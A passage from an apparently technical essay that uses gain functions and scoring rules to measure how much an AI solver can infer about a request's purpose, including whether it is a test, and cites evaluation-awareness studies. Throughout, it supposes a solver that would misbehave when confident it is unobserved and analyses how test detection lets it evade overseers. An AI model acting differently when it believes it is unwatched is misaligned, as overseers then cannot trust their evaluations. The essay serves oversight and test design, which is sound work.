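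The choice between a difference and a ratio is easier when the gains have real units. If $g$ measures money, additive leakage is the expected profit from seeing the output, and an attacker can compare it with the cost of the attack. A ratio doesn't allow that comparison, because knowing that an attack would triple one's winnings doesn't help in deciding whether to pay a hundred dollars for it. A solver might have to weigh the benefit against the risk that overseers notice an answer tailored to a purpose it was not supposed to know. A model of that decision needs the benefit and the risk on the same scale so that one can be subtracted from the other.

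Subtraction also cancels out benefits that the solver can't influence. Suppose we take $g_{\mathrm{id}}$ on the running example and add 1 to every gain when the request is a test, whatever the solver does. This adds 1/4 to the vulnerability both before and after the request. The solver has no new use for what it learns, so the leakage shouldn't change. The difference stays at 1/4, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, which lowers the multiplicative leakage from 1 bit to 0.58 bits.

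Ratios are better when the scale of the gains is arbitrary, because multiplying every gain by the same positive factor doesn't change the ratio. But a ratio needs a prior vulnerability above zero. If the observer stays silent until it sees the request, as in the alarm example, the prior vulnerability is zero and only the difference is meaningful.

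## Which gain functions describe guessing the purpose of a request?

A solver may need only part of the truth about a request, such as its general field or whether somebody is testing the solver. It might also be allowed a second guess. Several of these cases fit what Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, call a binary gain function. Each action is a set of purposes, and the solver gains 1 if the true purpose is in the set and 0 otherwise.

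Guessers of this type differ only in which sets they may choose. If every set contains a single purpose, the gain function reduces to $g_{\mathrm{id}}$. The solver must not be allowed to choose the set of all purposes, because it would then always win and no request could help it.

Interface A is easy to analyse for all of these guessers. One time in three the solver learns the exact purpose, and otherwise it keeps the beliefs it started with. So whenever a solver that knows the purpose can gain 1,

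$$V_g[\pi \triangleright A] = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} V_g(\pi).$$

Interface A closes a third of the gap between the prior vulnerability and 1, whatever the solver is trying to guess. The effect of interface B depends much more on what the solver is guessing.

### Properties, fields and second guesses

A solver that behaves differently under observation may care only whether a request is a test. It has two possible guesses:

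| Guess | Battery | Solar cell | Body armour | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Test" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Not a test" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Before any request arrives, the guess "not a test" is right with probability 3/4. Interface A raises the solver's chance of guessing correctly to 1/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 = 5/6. Under interface B, the label "energy" rules out a test and the label "armour" leaves even odds, so the solver is right with probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, the same as before. The label changes the solver's probability of a test from 1/4 to either 0 or 1/2, but in both cases "not a test" is still as good a guess as any.

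This result depends on how common tests are. Let $t < 1/2$ be the share of requests that are tests, and let $a$ be the share that are real armour requests. After the label "armour", the solver does better by switching its guess to "test" only if $t > a$, and the additive leakage is then $t - a$. So overseers who use interface B can keep this leakage at zero by sending no more armour-like tests than there are real armour requests.

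Another solver might slant its answers for all military customers, whatever product they make. Its gain function is a partition. It divides the purposes into groups that don't overlap, and each guess names one group.

| Guess | Battery | Solar cell | Body armour | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Energy" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Armour" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This solver starts with a 1/2 chance of guessing correctly. Interface A raises that chance to 2/3. Interface B raises it to 1 because its label is exactly what the solver has to guess.

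A solver that can return two candidate materials, each tailored to a different purpose, has two tries. Kawamoto and colleagues define the $k$-tries gain function by letting the observer choose any set of up to $k$ secrets. With four purposes and two tries, there are six pairs to choose from:

| Guess | Battery | Solar cell | Body armour | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery or solar cell | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
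| Battery or armour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Battery or test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Solar cell or armour | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solar cell or test | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Armour or test | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The figures are 1/2 before the request, 2/3 under interface A and 1 under interface B, the same as for the partition. They agree only because the labels of interface B happen to match the fields. If an interface instead revealed whether the purpose was in the pair "battery or test" or the pair "solar cell or armour", a solver with two tries would always succeed, but a solver guessing the field would learn nothing.

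Allowing more tries can reduce leakage, because extra tries also help a solver that has seen nothing. Under interface B, the additive leakage is 1/4 with one try, 1/2 with two, 1/4 with three, and zero with four. Under interface A, it falls with each added try, from 1/4 to 1/6 to 1/12 to zero.

### Near misses and goals with several parts

A guess can also be worth something without being right. Suppose the solver tailors its answer to the purpose it has guessed, and the tailoring is half as useful for a related purpose:

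| Guess | Battery | Solar cell | Body armour | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Battery" | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Solar cell" | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Armour" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| "Test" | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

This is a distance-based gain function, with related purposes at a distance of 1/2. Every guess has an expected gain of 3/8 before the request. Interface A raises the best expected gain to 7/12 and interface B raises it to 3/4.

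The table above is symmetric, but a gain function doesn't have to be. Consider a solver that would misbehave if it could be sure of getting away with it. It loses one opportunity among many if it mistakes a real armour request for a test, but its overseers catch it if it mistakes a test for a real request. We can represent this by changing two entries in the table, so that guessing "test" when the purpose is armour gains 0.95 and guessing "armour" when the purpose is a test gains 0. "Test" is then the better guess of the two whenever a test is more than one twentieth as likely as a real armour request.

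Under interface B, this solver treats every armour-like request as a test, so it behaves on real armour requests as it would under observation, which is good for its overseers. But it can infer from the label "energy" that nobody is testing it, so the overseers should also write some tests that look like energy requests.

Partial credit is a similar idea for goals with several parts. An electric car designer might want a material that conducts lithium ions, survives a crash and costs little, and a solver that recognizes two of these three wishes can already do a lot. The simplest such gain function is the share of the parts that the solver gets right. In the running example, the field and the specific use could each count as half of the purpose. This gives the same symmetric table as before, so the leakage figures for both interfaces stay the same as before.

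Some goals are met only if the solver guesses every part correctly. For secrets with two components, Kawamoto and colleagues define joint gain functions, under which a combined guess is worthless if its guess about either component is worthless. The simplest way to do this is to multiply the two gains. The difference between joint gain and partial credit grows with the number of parts. If a goal has four parts and the solver has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, its expected partial credit is 0.8, but it gets the whole goal right only 41% of the time.

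*When Not All Bits Are Equal* (2014) notes that the usual leakage measures work best for secrets that come in one piece and are equally valuable. The paper adds that, for richer secrets, it is often hard to find a gain function that is expressive enough without being over-complicated.

### Declining to guess

The last member of the family adds one row to $g_{\mathrm{id}}$:

| Guess | Battery | Solar cell | Body armour | Test |
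|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Battery" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Solar cell" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Armour" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Test" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No guess | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

This gain function fits a solver that can always give a standard answer of moderate value and risks doing worse if it tailors the answer to one purpose. The solver should guess only when one purpose has a probability above 1/2. Before the request, it declines to guess and gets 1/2. Interface A raises its expected gain to 2/3, because a third of the time it can guess with certainty. Under interface B, the expected gain stays at 1/2, because the best guess has an even chance of being right and so is no better than declining. Penalties for a detected attempt to influence someone also discourage guessing, but they depend on how people react.

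Interface A has the higher expected gain whenever the standard answer is worth between 1/4 and 1, not only when it is worth exactly 1/2. If the standard answer is worth $s$, the expected gain is $\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}s$ under interface A and the larger of 1/2 and $s$ under interface B.

### Which interface is safer?

| The solver's aim | Before the request | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|---|
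| Name the exact purpose | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Say whether it is a test | 3/4 | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| Name the field | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Name the purpose in two tries | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Come close, or get partial credit | 3/8 | 7/12 | 3/4 |
| Come close, when a false "test" costs little | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Name the purpose or decline for 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Which interface is safer depends on the solver. Interface A helps a solver that acts only when certain, because it occasionally provides certainty, while interface B helps a solver that can act on a short list. Interface B therefore suits a designer who mainly wants to hide tests, and interface A suits one who mainly wants to hide the customer's industry.

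### How well language models guess

Experiments on language models rarely mention gain functions, but every score implies one. A model's success rate is a lower bound on the posterior vulnerability, because a better observer might have guessed right more often from the same evidence. To get the leakage, we have to subtract what the model would have scored without the evidence.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) covers 202,590 ordinary chatbot conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model sorted the conversations into work, coursework and personal use, a partition with three groups. It agreed with one researcher's hand labels on 88% of a sample of 194. But personal use makes up 55% to 64% of conversations, depending on the country, so an observer who always guessed "personal" would be right that often without reading anything.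 Subtracting that rate from 88% leaves an additive leakage of about 0.24 to 0.33.

Even this figure is probably a little high. The reported kappa of 0.82, which measures agreement corrected for chance, is consistent with a labelled sample in which the three purposes were about equally common. The model's most frequent error was labelling personal conversations as work, and it would make that error more often on ordinary traffic, where personal conversations are more common. The labels also came from a reader of the conversation, not from the user, so the study can't measure how well a model guesses a purpose that the user kept private.

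*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) gives a similar figure for users' intentions at the start of a session. In a sample of 1,600 sessions, a model's labels agreed with human labels 83.9% of the time. Most disagreements involved opening messages that were brief, ambiguous, or had more than one intent. This is mildly encouraging for a designer who plans to accept only terse requests, because it suggests that the purpose of such requests may be harder to guess.

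### Most of the goal, but seldom all of it

Models do much worse when they have to recover an entire goal. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) used standard planning puzzles in which a simulated person wants between two and six facts to be true at the end. The model saw a stated goal with some of these facts deleted. It also saw the person's plan, the actions the person expected to see, which rested on mistaken beliefs about the starting situation. The model had to list everything the person wanted.

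| Model and puzzle | Parts of the goal found | Whole goal right | Hidden parts found | Hidden parts all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, Rovers | 88% | 52% | 75% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Satellite | 74% | 12% | 55% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, Satellite | 47% | 4% | 30% | 8% |

The share of parts found is a partial-credit score, while the share of goals entirely right corresponds to $g_{\mathrm{id}}$ applied to the whole list. On the Satellite puzzles, Qwen scores well on partial credit but poorly under $g_{\mathrm{id}}$. The gap is about what we would expect if the model found each part independently. If a goal had three hidden parts and the model had a 55% chance of finding each, it would find all three about 17% of the time.

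Which score matters depends on what the solver would do with its guess. If it could benefit from knowing any one of a user's wishes, the 74% score applies and should worry us. The 12% score would be more relevant if the solver needed the complete goal.

Sikes and Sreedharan warn that the score for all parts can mislead because it includes parts the model already had. If a person has four goals and the model repeats the two it was given, it scores 50% without inferring anything. In g-leakage terms, that 50% is prior vulnerability. The scores for hidden parts mostly avoid this problem.

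Another weakness of the partial-credit score is that it ignores wrong additions. Mistral-Small-24B found 63% of the goal parts in a block-stacking puzzle but got only 3% of the goals entirely right, and it added unwanted parts to 82% of its answers. A solver could list every possible part and always get full credit. Its prior vulnerability would then be 1, which would wrongly imply that no request could leak anything.

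Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, use a score that avoids this. They had models infer what a person was trying to do from screenshots and clicks, and they broke each intention into separate facts, such as booking a flight, to Los Angeles, on Friday. Precision is the share of the guessed facts that are true, and recall is the share of the true facts that appear in the guess. The F1 score combines them. If $w$ is the set of guessed facts and $x$ is the set of true ones, and we score each case separately, it is the gain function

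$$g(w,x) = \frac{2\,|w \cap x|}{|w| + |x|},$$

where the bars count the facts in a set. Adding a false fact increases the denominator and lowers the gain.

Cohen and colleagues also point out a limit on how accurately anyone can infer a user's purpose. In earlier work that they cite, different people's descriptions of the same session matched in only 80% of cases on the web and 76% on phones. Someone who picks a flight may have chosen it for its price or its departure time, but the clicks, which are the channel's output, are the same either way. An observer who has to guess the exact motive will therefore sometimes fail, however capable it is.

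A solver can get a better channel by asking questions. In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan let the models question another language model that played the person and knew the full goal. With one wording of the instructions, the share of hidden parts that Gemma found in the block-stacking puzzle rose from 33% to 66%. But the share of Rovers goals that Qwen got entirely right fell from 52% to 37%, and Qwen added unwanted parts much more often. An ideal observer would have ignored any answers that didn't help, but Qwen evidently didn't, so a fall in a model's score doesn't prove that an interface leaks less.

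### Three guesses about a stranger

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu et al., 2026) comes close to measuring $k$-tries leakage directly. The observer in the experiment is the recipient of an AI assistant's message, such as a hotel or a colleague, rather than the assistant itself, which knows the user's secrets from the start. The assistant answers a routine request on the user's behalf, with access to memories that include records of one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. A separate language model plays the recipient, reads only the reply, and ranks up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes.

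The researchers then subtract the success rate in a control condition, in which the assistant has the same memories without the sensitive records. The result resembles additive leakage, except that the baseline is a guess based on a reply written without those records instead of a guess made without seeing any reply. They count a case as a success if any of five sampled replies reveals the attribute, so the figures are higher than they would be for a single reply.

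Five assistants were told not to overshare. After subtracting the control, the recipient's first guess was right in 13.0% to 33.4% of cases, depending on the assistant, and one of its three guesses was right in 16.2% to 37.4%. Three of the assistants named the attribute outright in fewer than 1% of cases. The other correct guesses came from hints, such as asking the hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies.

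The second and third guesses added only about two to four percentage points. This resembles interface A more than interface B, in that a reply tends either to point to one attribute or to reveal little. The instructions may exaggerate this pattern, because the recipient is instructed to leave a guess blank rather than fill it arbitrarily, whereas an ideal observer would use every guess.

A solver that receives requests is in the same position as the hotel. A personal assistant that writes people's requests for them might add helpful details that reveal the purpose, even when told to be discreet.

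### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, is a case of guessing a yes-or-no property. *EvalDetectBench* measures it on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. Each model answers up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it served a real need or was an assessment. The model's score for that transcript is the share of its answers that point to an evaluation. *EvalDetectBench* selects the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one often worked badly for another.

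Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models. These figures come from asking the models directly, so they better reflect what a model could recognize than what it would notice unprompted. The deployment transcripts came from public sources, which may differ from any company's real traffic.

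How the test is set up makes a large difference. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute summarized tasks from its staff's real use of a coding assistant and ran the same tasks in a simulation that closely imitated the assistant's tools. A model then saw one real session and one simulated session and had to pick which one was the evaluation. Random guessing would succeed half the time. The best of the four models succeeded 62% of the time, and most did slightly worse than chance.

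The models could pick out the evaluation much more reliably when the simulated tasks gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. A realistic setting therefore doesn't help much if the task itself is suspicious. All four models date from 2025, and the trend in *EvalDetectBench* suggests that newer ones would do better.

Overseers might instead watch for models that say they are being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam says this on safety evaluations and on deployment prompts, which is a sensible way to compare hits with false alarms. The two rates were similar except on one evaluation about jailbreaks. If the rates were equal, the model's statements would carry no information about whether it was in a test. The model could still know, though, and the report cautions that a model's silence is not evidence that it doesn't know.

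*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) shows that what a model knows can differ greatly from what it says. The study examined the internal activations of six open-weight models, looking for a direction that separates evaluation prompts from real user prompts. At the best layer, this direction achieved an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested, and the internal signal hardly predicted which outputs would contain such a sign. The two kinds of prompt also differed in style and subject, which may explain part of the separation. Still, a solver's statements are not a reliable basis for estimating what it could guess.

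A solver may also recognize a test without acting on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it vary independently. The gain function for "is this a test?" covers only recognition.

### Why a good detector may leak nothing

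Even a high AUROC, such as 0.89, does not determine the leakage. AUROC is the posterior vulnerability in a game where the observer sees one random evaluation and one random piece of real use and has to say which is which. The prior in that game is always 1/2, but a solver normally sees one request at a time, and evaluations may be rare.

*EvalDetectBench* uses AUROC partly because it does not depend on the mix of evaluations and real use, and because it does not change if asking about evaluations raises a model's suspicion of everything equally. These properties are useful for comparing models, but they also mean that AUROC can't determine how much a particular interface leaks, since leakage depends on the mix.

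Suppose that one request in 100 is a test, and that a solver's internal detector raises an alarm on 90% of tests and 10% of real requests. The probability that a request is a test and sets off the alarm is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The probability that it is real and sets off the alarm is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. After an alarm, the probability of a test is therefore

$$\frac{0.009}{0.009 + 0.099} = \frac{1}{12}.$$

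The best single guess is still "not a test", with or without an alarm. The solver is right 99% of the time with or without the detector, so the leakage is zero. The detector would change the guess only if more than one request in ten were a test. If half of all requests were tests, the same detector would raise the solver's chance of guessing correctly from 0.5 to 0.9.

Besides the balance of tests and real requests, AUROC omits how a detector's errors divide between missed tests and false alarms. A second detector might catch only 80% of tests but never give a false alarm. For a detector that either raises an alarm or doesn't, AUROC, with ties counted as half, is the average of the share of tests it catches and the share of real requests it lets pass. The second detector therefore has an AUROC of 0.90, the same as the first.

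| Detector | Tests caught | False alarms | AUROC | Leakage if half of requests are tests | Leakage if 1 in 100 is a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Precise | 80% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.008 |

The two detectors are equally useful to the solver when tests are as common as real requests. When tests are rare, the sensitive detector is useless for a single guess, while the precise one achieves 80% of the greatest possible improvement of 0.01. An overseer who plans to rely on rare tests should therefore ask how many tests the solver could identify with almost no false alarms, because the AUROC alone isn't enough to determine this.

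The sensitive detector's zero leakage also depends on treating both kinds of mistake alike. If mistaking a real request for a test still gains 0.95, as for the cautious solver above, but mistaking a test for a real request gains nothing, "test" becomes the better guess once its probability passes 1/21, or about 4.8%. An alarm raises that probability from 1% to 8.3%, so the solver now changes its guess whenever the alarm sounds. The additive leakage is only about 0.004 on average, but the solver becomes careful on nine tests out of ten. Giving extra weight to rare secrets, as in the earlier cancer example, can have a similar effect.

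## Which gain functions describe ranking hypotheses about a user's goals?

A solver that names only one purpose discards most of its information about the others. If it instead ranks the possible purposes by likelihood or assigns each a probability, it can return a material that would serve the two most likely ones. It can also ask the user a question that distinguishes between them, or give a standard answer and wait for more requests.

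A list of hypotheses can be valuable to a solver that waits for more evidence, even when nothing has yet changed its best guess. In the running example, interface B is useless on its own to a solver that only has to say whether a request is a test. Suppose there is a second clue, such as an oddly tidy specification, which appears in 60% of tests and 30% of all other requests, whatever their field. This clue is also useless on its own, because a request that has it is a test with probability 0.15/(0.15 + 0.225) = 0.4. But if a request has both the clue and the label "armour", it is a test with probability 2/3, and the solver should change its guess. Using both sources raises the solver's chance of being right from 0.75 to 0.825. A solver that had kept only its first guess, "not a test", could not have combined them.

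### The position of the truth

The simplest list is an ordering. In their 2014 paper, Alvim and colleagues define a gain function whose actions are all the possible orderings of the secrets. If the ordering $f$ puts the true secret $x$ in place $i$, the gain is

$$g(f, x) = -i,$$

so the observer loses one point for being right first time, two for having the truth in second place, and so on.

The best ordering goes from the most probable secret to the least. To see why, imagine an ordering in which a less likely purpose stands directly ahead of a likelier one. Swapping the two improves the expected position by the difference between their probabilities, so the original ordering wasn't the best. If $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the secrets in decreasing order of probability, the prior vulnerability is therefore

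$$V_g(\pi) = -\sum_i i\, \pi_{x_i} = -G(\pi).$$

The quantity $G$ is the *guessing entropy*, the average number of guesses needed to find a secret when each guess can test only one candidate. Massey (1994) studied it in *Guessing and Entropy*, with the example of a codebreaker who must try secret keys one at a time. Shannon entropy instead applies when questions can be about whole sets of secrets.

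After a request, the solver reorders its list by the posterior probabilities. Averaging over requests and subtracting the prior value gives

$$\mathcal{L}^{+}_g(\pi, C) = G(\pi) - \sum_y p(y)\, G(p(\cdot \mid y)),$$

which is exactly the guessing-entropy leakage, the average number of guesses that the request saves.

In the running example, the expected position of the true purpose before any request is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5. Interface A puts the true purpose first a third of the time and otherwise changes nothing, so the expected position becomes 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2.5 = 2.0. Interface B always leaves two equally likely purposes, so the expected position becomes (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The leakage, measured as the drop in expected position, is 0.5 under A and 1.0 under B.

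These figures also follow from the earlier ones for guessers with several tries. A purpose ranked first is in the top one, the top two and the top three, while a purpose ranked third is only in the top three. Four minus the true purpose's position therefore equals the number of these shortlists that contain it. The same ordering is best for every shortlist length, so the leakages for the three shortlists add up to 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/2 for interface A and 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1 for interface B.

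A ratio works badly here because the gains are negative, and the ratio would depend on whatever constant we added to make them positive. Alvim and colleagues suspect that no gain function turns guessing-entropy leakage into multiplicative leakage in general.

### The long tail

Expected position has a serious weakness when the list is long. Massey shows how to construct distributions in which one value is almost certain but the expected number of guesses is as large as we like. For example, a solver might have 10,000 hypotheses about a request, with a probability of 99% on the first and the remaining 1% split equally among the others. The expected position of the truth is 51, the same as for a solver with 101 equally likely hypotheses, even though the Shannon entropy of the first solver's distribution is only about 0.21 bits.

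The tail can also dominate the leakage. Suppose an interface rules out half of the rare purposes and reveals nothing about whether the request has the common one. The expected position falls from 51 to about 26, a leakage of 25 places. But the solver's first hypothesis stays the same, and the chance that the truth is among its top ten rises only from 99.0009% to 99.0018%. A different interface might reveal whether the request has the common purpose. This could help a solver that acts only when sure a great deal, but it would improve the expected position by only a hundredth of a place.

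Real data can be worse than Massey's construction. Bonneau (2012), in *The science of guessing*, examined the passwords leaked from RockYou, a gaming website with 32 million accounts. About twenty users appeared to have chosen random strings of 128 bits. Those few alone push the expected number of guesses for the whole site to at least 2¹⁰⁶, even though many of the other passwords are easy to guess. No attacker would work through the list that far, and Bonneau therefore prefers measures that let the attacker give up. One is the chance of success within a fixed number of guesses, which is the gain function for several tries. Another is the number of guesses needed to reach a chosen rate of success. For a target of 95%, the solver with 10,000 hypotheses needs one guess, which describes its situation far better than 51 does. (This second measure is not a g-vulnerability, because it jumps by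 whole guesses as the probabilities change smoothly.)

A gain function can also reward only the top places in a ranking, giving more for higher ones. If the solver can prepare two materials but will develop the first more fully, we might give it 2 points for ranking the true purpose first, 1 for ranking it second and 0 otherwise, so the order of the remaining purposes doesn't matter. The expected gain is 3/4 before the request, 7/6 under interface A and 3/2 under interface B.

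I would use expected position only when the solver will work through its list to the end if necessary, for example by testing candidates until one succeeds. In nearly all other cases, a version that stops early seems more realistic.

### Putting a probability on each purpose

A ranking doesn't show whether the first hypothesis is much more likely than the second or equally likely. A solver needs to know this to decide whether to hedge or ask a question, so it needs a probability for each hypothesis.

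To turn such a list into a gain function, we let the actions be all possible lists of probabilities and choose a score $S(\omega, x)$ for each list $\omega$ and true purpose $x$. Weather forecasters have long used such scores. But many plausible scores reward an observer for misstating its beliefs. For example, suppose the score is the probability that the observer gave to the true purpose. If its beliefs are 40%, 30% and 30%, its expected score is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34 when it states them, but 0.4 when it claims to be certain of the first purpose.

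A *proper scoring rule* removes this incentive. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if, for any beliefs $\pi$ and any other list $\omega$,

$$\sum_x \pi_x\, S(\pi, x) \ \ge\ \sum_x \pi_x\, S(\omega, x),$$

and as strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $\omega = \pi$. The logarithmic score, whose leakage is Shannon leakage, is strictly proper. So is the quadratic or Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Up to a constant, it is the gain function

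$$g(\omega, x) = 2\omega_x - \sum_z \omega_z^2.$$

Its expected value is easy to rearrange:

$$\sum_x \pi_x\, g(\omega, x) = 2\sum_x \pi_x \omega_x - \sum_x \omega_x^2 = \sum_x \pi_x^2 - \sum_x (\pi_x - \omega_x)^2.$$

The last sum is the squared distance between the stated list and the observer's real beliefs, so the observer does best by stating its real beliefs. The vulnerability is then $V_g(\pi) = \sum_x \pi_x^2$, which is 1/4 when four purposes are equally likely and 1 when the observer is certain of the purpose.

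The quadratic vulnerability rises to 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2 under interface A and to (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2 under interface B. The two interfaces are therefore equal under the quadratic score, but B is worse under the logarithmic score.

The quadratic figures match those for naming the exact purpose only because, in this example, all the purposes that remain possible are equally likely, which makes the sum of squares equal the largest probability. The two measures differ when the solver only has to tell whether a request is a test. Interface B leaks nothing to a solver that must guess "test" or "not a test", but the quadratic vulnerability still rises from 5/8 to 3/4 because the label changes how likely a test is.

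Any gain function can also be turned into a proper scoring rule, because, as *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) points out, every decision problem generates one. We ask the solver for its probabilities, take the action that is best according to them, and score the solver by the result. The solver can't expect to gain by misstating its beliefs, since its true probabilities already select the action it expects to be best. Applying this to $g_{\mathrm{id}}$ gives what Gneiting and Raftery call the zero-one score, which is proper but not strictly proper. A solver that is 51% sure of a battery and one that is 99% sure name the same purpose, so their lists get the same score.

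### What each rule rewards

Proper scoring rules differ in which changes of belief they give the most weight. For yes-or-no questions, this difference can be described precisely. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) starts from simple decisions with a threshold, where one acts as though the event will happen if its probability is above $\theta$ and as though it won't otherwise. The threshold reflects how bad each mistake is, with a false alarm being $\theta/(1-\theta)$ times as bad as a missed event. Every proper scoring rule, apart from some technical exceptions, is a weighted mixture of these decisions.

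The zero-one score puts all its weight on the threshold 1/2, while the quadratic score weights every threshold equally. The logarithmic score gives the threshold $\theta$ a weight proportional to $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches 0 or 1. The cautious solver in the previous section treats a request as a test once the probability passes 1/21, and the logarithmic score gives that threshold about five and a half times as much weight as 1/2. It gives a threshold of 1/1000 about 250 times as much weight as 1/2.

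This difference can change which of two forecasters scores better. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four institutions' forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. By the quadratic score, the Korean Space Weather Agency did slightly better than Trinity College Dublin, with an average penalty of 0.184 against 0.193. By the logarithmic score, Trinity's penalty was 0.587 and the Korean agency's was infinite. The logarithmic penalty becomes infinite if a forecaster even once gives probability zero to what then occurs. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom they quote, thought it unacceptable to treat such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin".

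With more than two purposes, the rules also differ in how they treat the wrong ones. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) notes that the logarithmic rule is the only proper one that depends solely on the probability given to the truth. If a solver gives the true purpose a probability of 1/2, its logarithmic score is −1 however it divides the rest among the wrong purposes. Its quadratic score is 1/2 if it puts the rest on one wrong purpose and 2/3 if it spreads the rest evenly over three.

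Neither rule gives extra credit for putting weight on a related purpose. Gneiting and Raftery describe a family of scores that can. Let $d$ be a distance between purposes, and let $X$ and $X'$ be two purposes drawn independently from the stated list. The score is

$$S(\omega, x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\, d(X, X') - \mathbb{E}\, d(X, x).$$

This is proper if $d$ meets a technical condition, and it reduces to the quadratic score, apart from constants, when all wrong purposes are equally far from the truth. In the running example, we can satisfy the condition by setting the distance to 1/2 between purposes in the same field and 1 between purposes in different fields. The interfaces then no longer tie. The additive leakage is 5/48 (about 0.10) under A and 3/16 (about 0.19) under B. It is higher under B because B rules out all the more distant mistakes.

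| Score | Before the request | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected position (lower is better for the solver) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Two points for first place, one for second | 3/4 | 7/6 | 3/2 |
| Quadratic | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Logarithmic | −2 | −4/3 | −1 |
| Distance-sensitive | −5/16 | −5/24 | −1/8 |

### Beliefs for later use

If a solver will act on its beliefs later and we know which decision it will make, we should use the gain function for that decision. If we don't know the decision, the quadratic score is a reasonable default, since its losses are bounded and it doesn't favour any threshold.

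The logarithmic score has one advantage for a solver that will see many more requests. Under Bayes' rule, a purpose with zero probability stays at zero whatever evidence arrives later, so a solver that rules out the true purpose can never correct the mistake. The quadratic score gives this mistake a limited penalty. The logarithmic score gives it an infinite loss, which Selten disliked but which is easier to defend here because the mistake is permanent.

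Under any strictly proper rule, an ideal observer does best by reporting its posterior. The rules differ in how much leakage they assign to an interface and in how they score an observer that makes mistakes. A real solver will make mistakes, so a good score on one rule is not enough. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) study a forecaster whose yes-or-no predictions guide someone with unknown aims, and prove that optimizing a single rule, such as the quadratic score, can't guarantee good results for every user of the forecasts.

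Calibrated forecasts do provide this guarantee. A forecaster is calibrated if, when it says 30%, the event happens about 30% of the time. "Good results" here means that, in the long run, acting on the forecasts is hardly worse on average than always acting on the event's overall frequency. A forecaster who always states the overall frequency meets this modest standard. So an overseer who wants to know how useful a solver's beliefs could be for many different aims should check both how well calibrated they are and how sharply they distinguish one request from another.

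### Where the probabilities come from

To produce such a list from somebody's behaviour, an observer needs to know how likely that behaviour would be under each possible goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed an influential answer in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). Planning goes from a goal to actions, and their model runs it backwards. It assumes that people usually choose actions that bring them efficiently closer to what they want, with occasional lapses. For each goal, it calculates the probability that someone pursuing that goal would have acted as observed, and Bayes' rule then gives

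$$p(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto p(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})\, p(\text{goal}).$$

In the experiments, people watched a simple figure move around obstacles towards one of several marked places and judged where it was heading. The model's probabilities closely matched people's judgements, including their changes of mind when the figure changed direction.

Goal recognition, a branch of research on automated planning, developed a similar method for larger problems. Ramírez and Geffner (2010) compare two costs for each goal: the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. If $\Delta$ is the first cost minus the second, the probability of the observed actions is

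$$p(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta}},$$

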